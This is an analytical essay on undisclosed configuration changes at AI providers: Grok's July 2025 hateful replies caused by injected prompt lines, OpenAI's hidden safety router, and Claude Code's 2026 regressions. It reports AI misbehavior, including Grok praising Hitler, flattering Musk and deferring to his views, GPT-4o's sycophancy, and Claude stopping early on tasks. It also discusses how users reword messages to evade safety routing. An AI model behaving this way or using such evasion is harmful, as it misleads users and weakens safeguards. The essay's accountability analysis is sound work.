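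Staff noticed strange replies on Tuesday morning and disabled the bot at about 3:13 PM, a little over 16 hours after the update. According to *groks instructies*, a Dutch web page that reproduces the full statement, the update added eleven instructions. Most were harmless, such as instructions to avoid obvious remarks and leave out links. One was to be "extremely skeptical" and not defer blindly to mainstream authority. That instruction closely matches a line in the prompt that xAI published in May, so the retired block was probably related to the public prompt, perhaps as an earlier draft.

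To find the cause, xAI's engineers used ablation, which means removing part of the input and checking whether the behavior stops. They blamed three lines:

- Grok should "tell it like it is" and not fear offending "people who are politically correct"
- it should "understand the tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them
- it should reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

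In a thread full of hateful posts, the second line amounts to an instruction to sound hateful. The effect can build up, because Grok's replies become part of the thread and its next reply may imitate them too. xAI said the lines had reinforced hate speech already in a thread.

xAI published no numbers from these tests, including how many versions of the prompt it tried or how often Grok misbehaved with and without the three lines. Removing eleven lines one at a time takes only eleven tests but can miss a cause. If either of two lines is enough to produce the behavior, removing just one won't stop it. Testing every combination would take 2^11, or 2,048, versions of the prompt.

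### How an unchanged template produces a new prompt

The files in xAI's repository are templates written in a small language called Jinja. When a request arrives, code fills in gaps in the text and decides which blocks to include. *Grok 和 Claude 的 prompt 提示词学习*, a Chinese guide to the Grok and Claude prompts, reproduces part of the Grok 3 template. The line about searching the web appears unless a variable called disable_search is on. The block about memory appears only if enable_memory is on, and it contains one of two explanations of how to delete memories. The first explanation uses "tap" on a phone and "click" on a computer.

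That makes two possibilities for search and four for memory (no block, the first explanation in either wording, or the second), so this passage alone can produce eight different texts. All eight are at least visible to someone who reads the template. Text that the code adds from somewhere else is not, as an invented example shows:

```
Template (public, the same on both days)
    You are a reply bot. Answer the user's question.
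    {% if search_on %}You can search recent posts.{% endif %}

Code on Monday
    prompt = render(template, search_on=True)

Code on Tuesday
    prompt = render(template, search_on=True) + old_rules

Finished prompt on Monday
    You are a reply bot. Answer the user's question.
    You can search recent posts.

Finished prompt on Tuesday
    You are a reply bot. Answer the user's question.
    You can search recent posts.
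    Match the tone of the post.
```

The template has the same digest on both days, and a reader who compares the public files finds no difference. The extra sentence comes from old_rules, text stored elsewhere in the system.

Willison reported in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the "tell it like it is" line appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts. This fits xAI's account, since code could have added the line without anyone editing a template. But the repository would look the same under a less flattering explanation, that someone edited the live prompt and never published the edit.

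The exact wording of the line is also uncertain. *groks instructies* reproduces the full statement with "You tell like it is" in the list of eleven instructions and "You tell it like it is" in the list of instructions blamed for the problem. Nobody could check either version against a digest, because xAI never published one.

### The edits that readers could see

The repository did record other changes that week, and many people took these for the cause. The Verge reported in *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* that xAI added several lines to the public prompts on July 6 at 7:01 PM Eastern time. They included instructions to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided the claims were well substantiated.

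*Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) dates the change to Monday instead. Both dates may be right, since eWeek counted several updates between Sunday and Tuesday. On Tuesday, xAI deleted the line about politically incorrect claims but kept the one about biased media.

Publication worked quite well for these edits. Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, read the new lines and told Fortune that they explained why Grok's answers had moved to the right. Quiroz-Gutierrez's article appeared at 10:53 AM Eastern time on Tuesday, when the code update had been live for almost nine hours. It describes an answer that called electing more Democrats "detrimental", but it doesn't mention Hitler. Hansen had no means of knowing about the code update, which was not public.

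According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok through the API, using system prompts from different dates. The July 11 prompt moved the answers further right on more than half of the questions. For example, Grok said there were "potentially infinite" genders with the July 8 prompt and two with the July 11 prompt. This design isolates the effect of the published text. But if the reporters took their July 8 prompt from the repository, it lacked the eleven extra instructions, and they were testing a version of Grok that people on X didn't get until after the fix.

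The line about politically incorrect claims soon returned. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* quotes a version from after the shutdown that asks for "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". Reports differ on when the line returned, perhaps because the repository held separate files for Grok 3, Grok 4 and the bot, so xAI could delete a sentence from one file and leave it active in another.

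### Which change caused the replies?

NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) attributed the behavior to Sunday's edit. This was reasonable because the edit was recent and public, and it encouraged provocative claims. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told PolitiFact that a single sentence can fundamentally change how these systems respond.

The timing favors xAI's explanation. About 31 hours passed between the publication of the Sunday lines and the code update, and the praise of Hitler dates from Tuesday. If the Sunday lines had been enough to cause it, one would expect similar replies on Monday. This argument assumes that the lines went live at about the time xAI published them, which an outsider can't confirm. Grok had already written on Saturday that Jewish executives "dominate leadership" in Hollywood studios, although eWeek thought the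 offensive posts had started only after the weekend's changes. The Monday update can't explain the Saturday reply, and the Sunday lines can't either unless xAI was using them before it published them.

The two changes may also have worked together. One allowed Grok to be politically incorrect, and the other told it to match its users' tone. xAI could have tested this by running the prompt with neither change, with each one alone, and with both. Its statement doesn't mention the Sunday lines.

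Musk had offered a simpler explanation on July 9, before the company's statement. He wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", according to Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025). This fits some of the exchanges fairly well, since NPR found neo-Nazi accounts goading the bot into recommending a second Holocaust. But Engadget noted that some Nazi references came without prompting, and Musk didn't explain why Grok became so much more compliant when it did.

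Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR he wasn't surprised, because developers initially train these models on unfiltered text from the internet. Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council pointed out that Grok had already used the phrase "every damn time" hundreds of times. The phrase can be an antisemitic meme about Jewish surnames. He still blamed the recent prompts for turning Grok into "an antisemitism machine". Training can explain why Grok was able to write such things, but a sudden change in its behavior also needs a recent cause.

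Members of the US House of Representatives wrote to Musk on July 10 to ask what xAI had changed. They suspected that the replies reflected biases in the weights. Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, replied in August in a letter obtained by Jewish Insider. She called the episode "a bug, plain and simple" and denied that it had involved any change to the model's weights, underlying data or fine-tuning. Her denial does not rule out a change to the weights a few days earlier. Musk had announced on July 4 that xAI had improved Grok "significantly", which may have meant new weights.

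xAI's account is the best available explanation of why the replies became so extreme on July 8. It rests on the company's word, though, and it doesn't rule out a contribution from Sunday's edit or from the model itself.

### Why the repository is not an append-only log

Git, the software that keeps the history of such a repository, has some features of a log. Each saved change, or commit, has an ID that Git computes by hashing the contents together with the previous commit's ID. If xAI altered the prompt in an old commit, that commit and all later ones would get new IDs, much as replacing e2 would have changed the root in the four-entry log.

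Git doesn't stop the owner from rewriting the history. A branch name such as "main" is a label for the latest commit, and the owner can move it to a rewritten chain with a single command. Someone who had saved the old commit IDs would notice, but a new visitor would see a consistent history. The owner doesn't have to issue signed tree heads, and no witness checks that the new chain extends the old one. In the fall of 2025, xAI's GitHub page listed 358 forks of the repository, which are copies in other people's accounts. Comparing the repository with those copies could expose a rewrite, but nobody is responsible for doing so. Nothing suggests that xAI has rewritten the history.

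The commit dates are no more secure. Git normally takes them from the clock of the committer's computer, but the committer can set any other date. GitHub records when a commit reaches its servers, but that time isn't part of the commit. The time of 7:01 PM on July 6 is probably accurate, but a company that wanted to backdate a change could do so.

The most serious weakness is that the repository isn't connected to xAI's servers. Willison said that xAI updated it by hand and recommended that it update automatically whenever the company deployed new prompts. Automatic updates would prevent late and forgotten entries, but they alone would probably not have caught the July 7 change, because it affected only the code and not the prompt templates that would trigger an update.

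### Later episodes and the end of the updates

Within days of the shutdown, users found that Grok 4, a new model, often searched X for Musk's opinions before answering questions about abortion or Israel. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) found no published instruction to do this. Willison suggested that the model connected its developer, xAI, with Musk, the company's owner, and therefore treated his views as relevant. xAI largely agreed, and on July 15 it added an instruction to Grok's system prompt that answers "must stem from your independent analysis".

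Nothing was missing from the published prompt in this case. The behavior came from the weights and the search tool, and xAI said it was also working on a fix to the model. A related fault arose without any change by xAI. When users asked for Grok's last name, the model searched the web, found a viral meme about the July 8 replies and answered "MechaHitler". Even a perfect configuration log would have had no entry for this, because only the content on the web had changed.

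In November 2025, Grok began to praise Musk extravagantly, writing that he was fitter than LeBron James, funnier than Jerry Seinfeld and better at resurrection than Jesus. The Verge's *Grok’s Elon Musk worship is getting weird* reports that only the version on X did this. The private chatbot wrote that James had a significantly better physique.

xAI had updated the public prompts three days earlier. The additions banned "snarky one-liners" and told Grok not to base its answers on beliefs that Musk had stated, which ought to have reduced the praise if it did anything. The Verge found nothing in the repository that clearly explained the behavior. The difference between the two versions of Grok points to something specific to X, such as the bot's own prompt, its code or the posts it was reading. After July, text added by code was an obvious suspect, but the public files could neither confirm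 this nor rule it out.

The November update may have been the last. xAI had already gone without updating the repository from September 2 until at least late October. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a statistics page apparently from about May 2026, lists the latest commit as six months old and the maintainers as inactive. In April, Willison (2026) called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts of its chat products, which suggests that he no longer counted xAI. There is no sign that the updates resumed later in 2026.

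If xAI's prompt repository stops being updated, readers can't tell whether xAI has stopped changing its prompts or only stopped publishing them. A certificate log avoids this problem because its operator must regularly sign a fresh tree head, even when there are no new entries. If nobody maintains the log, readers can soon tell from its old signature.

### What a log would have recorded

| | July 2025 |
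|---|---|
| Change goes live | July 8, about 06:00 UTC, according to xAI |
| Log entry | None in a log of templates; just before the change in an enforced log of code or finished prompts |
| First public report | July 8, at an uncertain hour |
| Provider's explanation | July 12, about 06:15 UTC |
| Fix | July 8, about 22:13 UTC, when xAI disabled the bot |

Whether the change would have been in the log depends on what "the system prompt" means. A provider could publish digests of the template, of the code that builds the prompt, or of the finished prompt:

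| Component in the log | New digest on July 7? | What a readable log would have added |
|---|---|---|
| Template | No | Nothing |
| Prompt-building code | Yes, if the log covers the upstream code | The changed code, if xAI was willing to publish it |
| Finished prompt | Yes | All eleven instructions |

A log of prompt templates would have been as misleading as the repository. Even an enforced log would have shown an unchanged prompt, with valid proofs, while Grok was praising Hitler. Those proofs would have covered only the template, and the extra instructions came from code outside it.

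A digest of the code would have shown when the update happened but little else. Companies change their code constantly, so a reader would have had trouble picking out one deployment on a Monday night. The output can also change without an edit to the code, for example if someone switches on a stored setting that makes the code add the old rules, so the log would need to cover every file and setting that the code reads.

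The finished prompt is the best candidate for logging because it is what the model receives. But it includes the date and the user's words, so nearly every request would have a different digest, and a readable log would expose private conversations. The provider could replace those parts with placeholders before hashing. The remaining text would have a limited number of versions, like the eight in the Grok 3 passage, and the log would need an entry only when a new version first appeared. The log would have gained at least one entry on July 7, showing eleven added lines in plain English.

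An outside reader could have understood those lines but probably wouldn't have predicted their effect. "Reply in the same language as the post" is a sensible instruction, and reflecting the tone of a post is sensible in most conversations. Journalists might have noticed the line about offending people, but Sunday's edit was just as provocative, and even after Hansen publicly explained that edit on Tuesday morning, xAI didn't switch off the bot until the replies had become a scandal.

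xAI's own staff had the most to gain from such an entry. Like a bank that finds a certificate it never ordered, xAI could have recognized these instructions as a mistake, since by its own account it had never meant to add them. A program that compared each new finished prompt with the changes that staff had approved would have found eleven lines that nobody had asked for. It could have held back the update at 11 PM, when the alternative was to wait for employees to notice the replies the next morning.

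## ChatGPT in September 2025: messages sent to a different model

In late September 2025, ChatGPT subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o found that another model was answering some of their messages, while the menu still showed GPT-4o. Such a switch requires no change to GPT-4o's weights or system prompt, because another model writes the reply.

### How a router works

A router contains a classifier, a program that reads each message and scores it on something such as how likely the writer is to be in distress. The router picks a model by comparing the score with a threshold. Suppose that "I had a rough day" scores 0.4 and "I can't go on like this" scores 0.8. With a threshold of 0.6, only the second message goes to a different model. If the company lowers the threshold to 0.3, both messages do, even though the models have not changed.

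In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 with a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the choice depended on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on new data, including when users switched models by hand. Later that month, The Decoder reported that OpenAI had added modes users could select manually and brought back GPT-4o. People who then picked GPT-4o by name could reasonably assume that no router was involved.

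### From the announcement to the discovery

On September 2, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the router would "soon" send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, "regardless of which model a person first selected". The post gave no start date, and the ChatGPT release notes for September don't record the start. OpenAI first mentioned the routing in the release notes on October 3, as something it had already been doing.

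Users noticed before that. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025) credits the discovery to a thread on X, posted at 10:24 UTC on Saturday, September 27, according to its ID number. The thread said that ChatGPT was sending messages to gpt-5-chat-safety, a model that OpenAI had not documented.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded on X at 20:13 UTC on September 27, less than ten hours after the thread, according to the ID of the post that Lex cites. Lex dates the statement to September 28, the date under which Willison (2025) posted the text. Turley wrote that OpenAI had started testing a safety routing system for "sensitive and emotional topics". He said that it worked message by message, that each switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

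Asking ChatGPT which model it is may not reveal which model wrote an earlier reply, because the router classifies each message separately. If a user asks after a rerouted reply, GPT-4o might receive the question and truthfully name itself, although a different model wrote the earlier reply.

### What the network data showed

A browser can display the data that a web app exchanges with the provider's servers. Lex examined 48 exchanges from one user. In the rerouted ones, a field named model_slug contained gpt-5-chat-safety, and other fields indicated that an "autoswitcher" was on and had selected the model.

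This is strong evidence that switching took place. The labels came from OpenAI's own servers, The Decoder reports that other users found similar results, and Turley confirmed the system, though not the label. But Lex's user had chosen GPT-5. For GPT-4o, the evidence is Turley's statement, which refers to "strong reactions to 4o responses", and user reports. *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, one such report on OpenAI's forum, describes repeated notices that GPT-5 had answered while the menu still showed GPT-4o.

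That notice also weakens the claim that the switching was secret. Since August, users had been able to hover over the "Regenerate" button to see which model had written a reply. But few people would check this after every message, and OpenAI had not told them there was a reason to.

The label doesn't reveal what gpt-5-chat-safety was. It could have been a separately trained model, or ordinary GPT-5 with a stricter system prompt.

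The evidence about what triggered the switch is weaker. Lex's best example is a pair of requests to summarize a reply. "Distil that last reply for me" stayed with GPT-5, but "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" went to the safety model. Lex concludes that the praise and the use of "Nexus", the user's name for the chatbot, caused the switch. That is plausible, but the two requests followed different messages, and the router may have used the earlier conversation too. A proper test would send both versions many times from the same point in the same chat. One user's exchanges also can't show how often the router switched models for other users.

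### Announced and reported scope

| Source | What leads to a switch | Model that takes over |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September 2 | Some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress | A reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking |
| Turley, September 27 | "Sensitive and emotional topics" | A reasoning model, or a GPT-5 designed for such topics |
| Lex, September 28 | Affection toward a persona, questions about the model's identity | gpt-5-chat-safety |
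| OpenAI, October 3 | Sensitive parts of conversations, such as signs of acute distress | GPT-5 Instant, if the user had chosen GPT-5 Auto or a non-reasoning model |
| Users in November | Venting about work, violence in Dungeons & Dragons, romantic language | GPT-5.1 Thinking mini |

The last row comes from The Decoder's report on an OpenAI question-and-answer session on Reddit. In September, The Decoder had also mentioned a second label, gpt-5-a-t-mini, apparently used for requests for something illegal. Neither the September 2 post nor Turley's statement covers that use.

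OpenAI's post gave acute distress as an example of a sensitive conversation. Lex accuses OpenAI of contradicting a promise to intervene only in acute distress, which OpenAI had not quite made. Still, readers of the post would not have expected a compliment to the chatbot to count as a sensitive conversation. The heise article *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* noted that it wasn't clear how sensitive a topic had to be.

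### Safety and consent

OpenAI had reason to worry about GPT-4o, which had been notably sycophantic that spring. In its September post, the company argued that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave more specific evidence. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to difficult messages. Compared with GPT-4o, the new GPT-5 gave 39 percent fewer undesired replies on severe mental health symptoms, 52 percent fewer on suicide and self-harm, and 42 percent fewer on emotional reliance. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time, but the differences are large.

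The results are for the GPT-5 version OpenAI introduced on October 3, so they don't show how well gpt-5-chat-safety performed in September. The version matters because, on OpenAI's automated test of difficult mental health conversations, 92 percent of the October model's replies met the company's standard, compared with 27 percent for the previous GPT-5.

Even a good classifier would reroute many messages from people who were fine. OpenAI estimates that 0.05 percent of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts. If a router caught 90 percent of these and wrongly flagged 1 percent of all other messages, then out of a million messages it would correctly reroute 450 and wrongly reroute 9,995. About 96 percent of the switches would be mistakes. OpenAI accepts some false positives when it measures such conversations, and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease.

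Affected users mainly experienced the feature through its mistakes. In *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, Nield quotes one who called the model menu "basically UI theater" and notes that users could not turn the routing off. Many had paid for a particular model. At the Reddit session, users asked for a switch to disable the router, and some neurodivergent users complained that the intervention made ChatGPT harder for them to use. The Decoder cautions that this forum attracts enthusiasts, while most ChatGPT users never explore the model menu. *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT* reports that many experts and users welcomed the safety features.

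The users who complained wanted to be told when a message was rerouted and to be able to turn rerouting off. OpenAI could have told them, with little loss of safety, by putting a visible line above each rerouted reply. An off switch is harder to justify, because someone who has become dependent on GPT-4o would probably be among the first to use it.

### What users see now

The dispute over GPT-4o ended when OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, but safety routing continued. In October 2026, OpenAI told Plus and Pro subscribers on its page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* that Instant no longer switched to a higher thinking level for complex requests, but that "ChatGPT can still switch automatically for safety". By late November, OpenAI had removed that sentence. Readers can't tell whether it ended the routing or only shortened the page.

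Anthropic is more explicit about a similar mechanism. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists the subjects that can cause a switch, including offensive cybersecurity and, for Opus 5.5, some biology. Users see a notice when a switch happens, and each reply from the other model is labeled with that model's name. Users can also turn switching off, and the conversation then pauses when the classifier flags a message. Pausing works well for requests about dangerous knowledge, where it is safe, but it would be a poor response to someone who has just written about suicide.

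### What a log would have recorded

| | September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Change goes live | Unknown, but by September 27 |
| Log entry | Just before the test began, in an enforced log |
| First public report | September 27, 10:24 UTC, or earlier |
| Provider's explanation | September 2, in advance; September 27, 20:13 UTC |
| Fix | None; OpenAI changed the destination on October 3 |

A configuration log that covered the router would have given the missing start date. Users who noticed a change of tone could have connected it with the September 2 announcement without inspecting network data. The log could also have listed the models available to the router. Entries for those models would have shown whether gpt-5-chat-safety had its own weights or only its own system prompt.

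The rules are harder to log usefully. The log could publish a written policy, but a trained classifier is another file of numbers, so readers would see only its digest. If OpenAI retrained the router often, the log would fill with new digests, and readers could mistake the start of safety routing for a routine update. The list of permitted models should therefore have its own entries, since it changes less often and people can read it.

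With such a list, users would probably have complained sooner or moved sensitive chats elsewhere. It is less likely that OpenAI would have reversed course, since it kept the router after a public outcry and more than 1,200 comments at the Reddit session.

### A signed record for each reply

A configuration log has one entry per change, so it can't show which model the router chose for a particular message. If the router can choose among three models, a conversation with ten replies could have used any of 3^10, or 59,049, sequences of models, and the log would be the same for all of them.

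To settle the matter, the provider would have to send a signed record with each reply. An invented example might contain:

```
Time             September 27, 2025, 09:40 UTC
Model selected   gpt-4o
Model used       gpt-5-chat-safety, weights 51d0…7e2a
Router version   log entry 8412
Reply digest     a94c…03bf
Signature        (made with the provider's key)
```

The user's software would hash the reply, check the signature and look up the weights and the router version in the public log. The record would stay with the user, so nobody else would learn what the conversation was about. The model_slug field was already an unsigned version of this, but anyone can fake a screenshot of a text field. A signature would stop users from inventing a switch and OpenAI from denying one. It would also help with accidental misrouting, which affected some Claude requests that year, provided the record named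 the model that actually ran, not the one that was supposed to run. Proving that to outsiders would again require signed evidence from the hardware.

Signed records would not show how common the switches were. A daily count of rerouted messages from the provider would have shown this better than 48 exchanges from one account.

### Would publishing the rules help people evade them?

Publishing details of the safety checks could help people evade them, depending on how much the provider publishes. With the complete classifier, someone seeking help with a weapon could test thousands of wordings on their own computer until one got through. A list of subjects is much less useful to them, and both companies now publish such lists. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* names the two fields and describes the kind of detail to leave out, but doesn't give the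 rules that trigger a check.

A digest reveals almost nothing about the logged file unless the file has few possible contents. If it contains only a threshold with two decimal places, for example, anyone can hash the 101 values from 0.00 to 1.00 and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to the file before hashing prevents this.

The signed records would probably help evaders more than a list of subjects would, because a user who sees which model replied can reword the message and try again. From Lex's pair of requests, a user could already guess that leaving out the compliment avoids the switch. Evasion does little harm when someone only wants GPT-4o to summarize a reply, but a person in crisis might learn to hide the signs that would have brought a more careful answer. When users seek dangerous knowledge, the provider can make repeated attempts expensive. Anthropic shows users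 every switch but charges for some blocked requests, including those its biology classifier stops, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

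## Claude in 2025 and 2026: default settings, a context bug and serving faults

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming assistant. It runs on a developer's computer and passes the developer's request to a Claude model, which reads and edits files and runs commands to carry it out. In March and April 2026, many developers complained that it had become careless and forgetful. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The models' weights stayed the same, and developers who called the models directly through the API were not affected.

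| Change | Live in 2026 | Days | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | 34 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Deletion of earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | 15 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Word limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | 4 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

### Medium effort by default

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, Claude Code ran the model at high effort by default. Some users found that it reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the model was slightly less intelligent at medium effort but much faster on most tasks. Medium effort also made users' allowances last longer. On March 4, the company made medium the default.

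Anthropic announced the change unusually well, with a dialog in the product that explained the reasons and a changelog entry for Claude Code the same day that called medium effort "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness". Some people still missed it. When Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team (bcherny) defended the decision on Hacker News, one user replied that he had noticed the new default only when the quality "nosedived", and that he had lost about a day of work. Anthropic added a notice at startup and a more visible effort selector, but most users stayed on medium. It reversed the decision on April 7 and later called the medium default the wrong tradeoff.

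According to the changelog, high effort returned on April 7 only for Team and Enterprise customers, people paying through the API and users of cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock. Individual Pro and Max plans went back to high with version 2.1.117, on April 22, according to Anthropic's release notes. For a Max subscriber who never changed the setting, the change therefore lasted 49 days and ended two days after the date by which Anthropic says it had resolved all three issues. The March entry covers only Opus 4.6 for Max and Team subscribers, and no later entry gives the day when Pro subscribers, Enterprise customers or users of Sonnet 4.6 got medium effort.

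Anthropic writes in its report that it never intentionally degrades its models. This is consistent with the March change only if "models" means the weights, because the company's own tests had shown somewhat lower intelligence at medium effort. OpenAI's 2023 statement that it hadn't updated "the model" had the same ambiguity.

### Reasoning that disappeared

While Claude works on a task, Claude Code keeps its reasoning in the conversation so that on the next turn the model can see why it made an edit. The server also caches the processed conversation so that it needn't process everything again for each request. The cached copy expires after an hour without activity. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) quotes Cherny's extreme example of a 900,000-token conversation, in which the first message after a break would use up a significant part of the user's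 allowance.

Anthropic decided to shorten conversations resumed after a break by clearing old reasoning once, when the user came back. Instead, the code that shipped on March 26 cleared it on every turn until the session ended. Suppose Claude wrote three blocks of reasoning after the break, A, B and C. The next request should have contained all three, but it contained only C. Claude could still see that it had changed a file, but could no longer see why. If the user sent a message during a task, the code cleared even the reasoning from that task.

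The bug also made sessions more expensive, because a conversation with a block missing no longer matches the cached copy. One user estimated that spring that Amazon charged $15 for a million tokens of new Opus input and $1.50 for a million cached tokens. At those prices, a request of 900,000 tokens would cost $13.50 with nothing cached and $1.35 with everything cached. Anthropic believes these cache misses are why some users reported that their allowances ran out early.

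The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's staff. Anthropic calls sessions that have sat idle a corner case, but Willison (2026), in a post with the same title as the company's report, counted 11 of them open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones. A test suite that starts a fresh session for each test would never trigger the bug.

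### Twenty-five words between tool calls

Opus 4.7, released on April 16, tends to write a lot. According to Anthropic, this makes it smarter on hard problems but uses more tokens. To shorten its output, the company added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that began "Length limits: keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words." A tool call is a single action, such as reading a file. The line also capped final responses at 100 words unless the task required more.

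In hindsight, the line probably did harm by limiting the notes a model writes between two actions. Those notes stay in the conversation, where the model can use them as working, much as written steps helped the March 2023 version of GPT-4 with prime numbers. Anthropic had tested the line for several weeks, and its evaluations had shown no decline. It ran line-by-line ablations of the prompt on a broader set of evaluations only while investigating the complaints. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the line on April 20.

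A drop that small is hard to find. Suppose a model solves 70 percent of a set of programming tasks, and a new prompt lowers this to 67. With 100 tasks per version, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so the drop disappears in the noise. It takes about 1,900 tasks per version before 3 points amount to two standard errors. (Running both prompts on the same tasks reduces the number, since some tasks are hard for either.)

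Broad testing, by contrast, can produce false alarms. If 20 independent evaluations each have a 5 percent chance of one, the chance of at least one is 64 percent. Anthropic hasn't published how many evaluations it ran or how large they were, so outsiders can't judge whether the 3 percent drop was real. The drop appeared with two models, which makes a fluke less likely, and removing one line of text took the company almost no effort.

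At least one outsider had read the limits and liked them before they reached the public on April 16. *What we can all learn from the Claude Code source* (2026), an April 1 blog post about the program's exposed source code, found that Anthropic's employees got a different system prompt from everyone else. Their prompt had the limits of 25 and 100 words, while the public version just asked Claude to be "extra concise". The post presented the employees' version as a lesson for people who build such tools.

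### Why it looked like one vague decline

On April 1, two of the changes were live at once. A developer who had kept the default and resumed yesterday's session got less reasoning, and Claude then forgot most of it. A colleague who had set effort to high and started a new session had neither problem. The same person could encounter the bug in one window and not in another. By April 12 the bug was gone and some customers were back on high effort, but on April 16 word limits took effect for nearly everyone. Users complained of different problems at different times, with no clear pattern.

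Anthropic started looking into them in early March, but says that they were hard to distinguish at first from the normal variation in user feedback. Its staff were also poorly placed to see the problems:

- Many of them used a test version of Claude Code instead of the public one.
- An internal experiment with message queues got in the way of reproducing the context bug.
- An unrelated change to how the program displays reasoning suppressed the bug in most terminal sessions, even in the public version.

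*How Claude Code Builds a System Prompt* (2026) shows that the program assembles its instructions from conditional parts, some of which differ for Anthropic's staff. If the staff prompt had contained the word limits since at least April 1, the April 16 change would not have affected employees, so they would not have noticed it.

Finding and confirming the cause of the context bug took more than a week, and 50 days passed between the first change and the report that explained all three. Rajesh Jethwa, a software executive quoted in LeadDev, welcomed the report but said it came only days after the final fix. By then some users had canceled their subscriptions, and others told Fortune (2026) that the company's earlier responses had made them feel "gaslit".

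### An analysis of 6,852 sessions

The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. On April 2 she filed a GitHub issue titled "Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates", which collected more than 2,200 reactions within days, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* (2026). She filed it as StellarAccident, and PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* reports that people linked the account to her through a LinkedIn post.

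Claude Code saves a transcript of each session on the user's computer. The analysis behind the issue draws on 6,852 of these files from four projects, with 234,760 tool calls between January 30 and April 1. Its full text, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), credits someone called Ben with building the analysis tools, so the sessions may well have been his rather than Laurenzo's. The analysis mainly counted how often Claude read files before changing them.

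| | January 30 to February 12 | February 13 to March 7 | March 8 to 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

This is much better evidence than a screenshot because it measures what the program did on real work over two months. It supports the complaint that Claude had begun editing before reading.

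As InfoQ writes, the symptoms in the analysis align closely with the causes Anthropic identified, but the timing does not fit Anthropic's explanation very well. The weekly figures fell from 5.2 reads per edit in the week of February 9 to 2.8 the following week, and the ratio was still 2.5 in the week of March 2. Most of the decline therefore came before the first of the three changes.

Cherny suggested another cause for the decline in February. On February 9, with Opus 4.6, Claude Code had switched to adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to reason. A user in the same discussion sent him transcripts of bad sessions. He found that they had run at high effort throughout, but that Claude had not reasoned at all on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number. He suggested turning adaptive thinking off. The user did, and reported similar results. Anthropic's April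 23 report doesn't mention adaptive thinking, so it is unclear how much of the decline the change caused.

The analysis gave a different explanation, that Anthropic was rationing Claude's reasoning, because the reasoning had vanished from the stored transcripts between March 5 and 12. Cherny replied that the company had only stopped displaying it. Evidence in the analysis supports his account. Each block of reasoning carries a signature, a string of characters whose length correlates at 0.97 with the length of the reasoning, so one can estimate the length of the hidden text. The median estimate was about 560 characters in the first days of March and about 600 after the text had disappeared, so hiding the reasoning evidently didn't shorten it. The estimates don't show a drop from the lower effort default either, though we don't know which setting these sessions used. Nobody outside Anthropic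 could check that the signatures still worked the same way once the text was hidden.

There are other reasons for caution:

- Claude wrote the analysis, including a closing plea to get its ability to think back.
- The good period is thin. From the published percentages, it contains about 1,160 edits, against about 14,900 in the bad one.
- In early March, the user went from at most three sessions at a time to as many as ten or more, spread over ten projects. Different work with less supervision could change the ratio of reads to edits even if Claude stayed the same.
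- A script that caught Claude trying to stop early fired 173 times after March 8 and never before. But its author wrote it in response to such incidents, so the zero may only mean that the script did not exist yet.

The decline still appears real, since the fall in February is steep and precedes the move to many parallel sessions. But the data can't establish its cause without a list of dated changes.

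### Faults nobody intended

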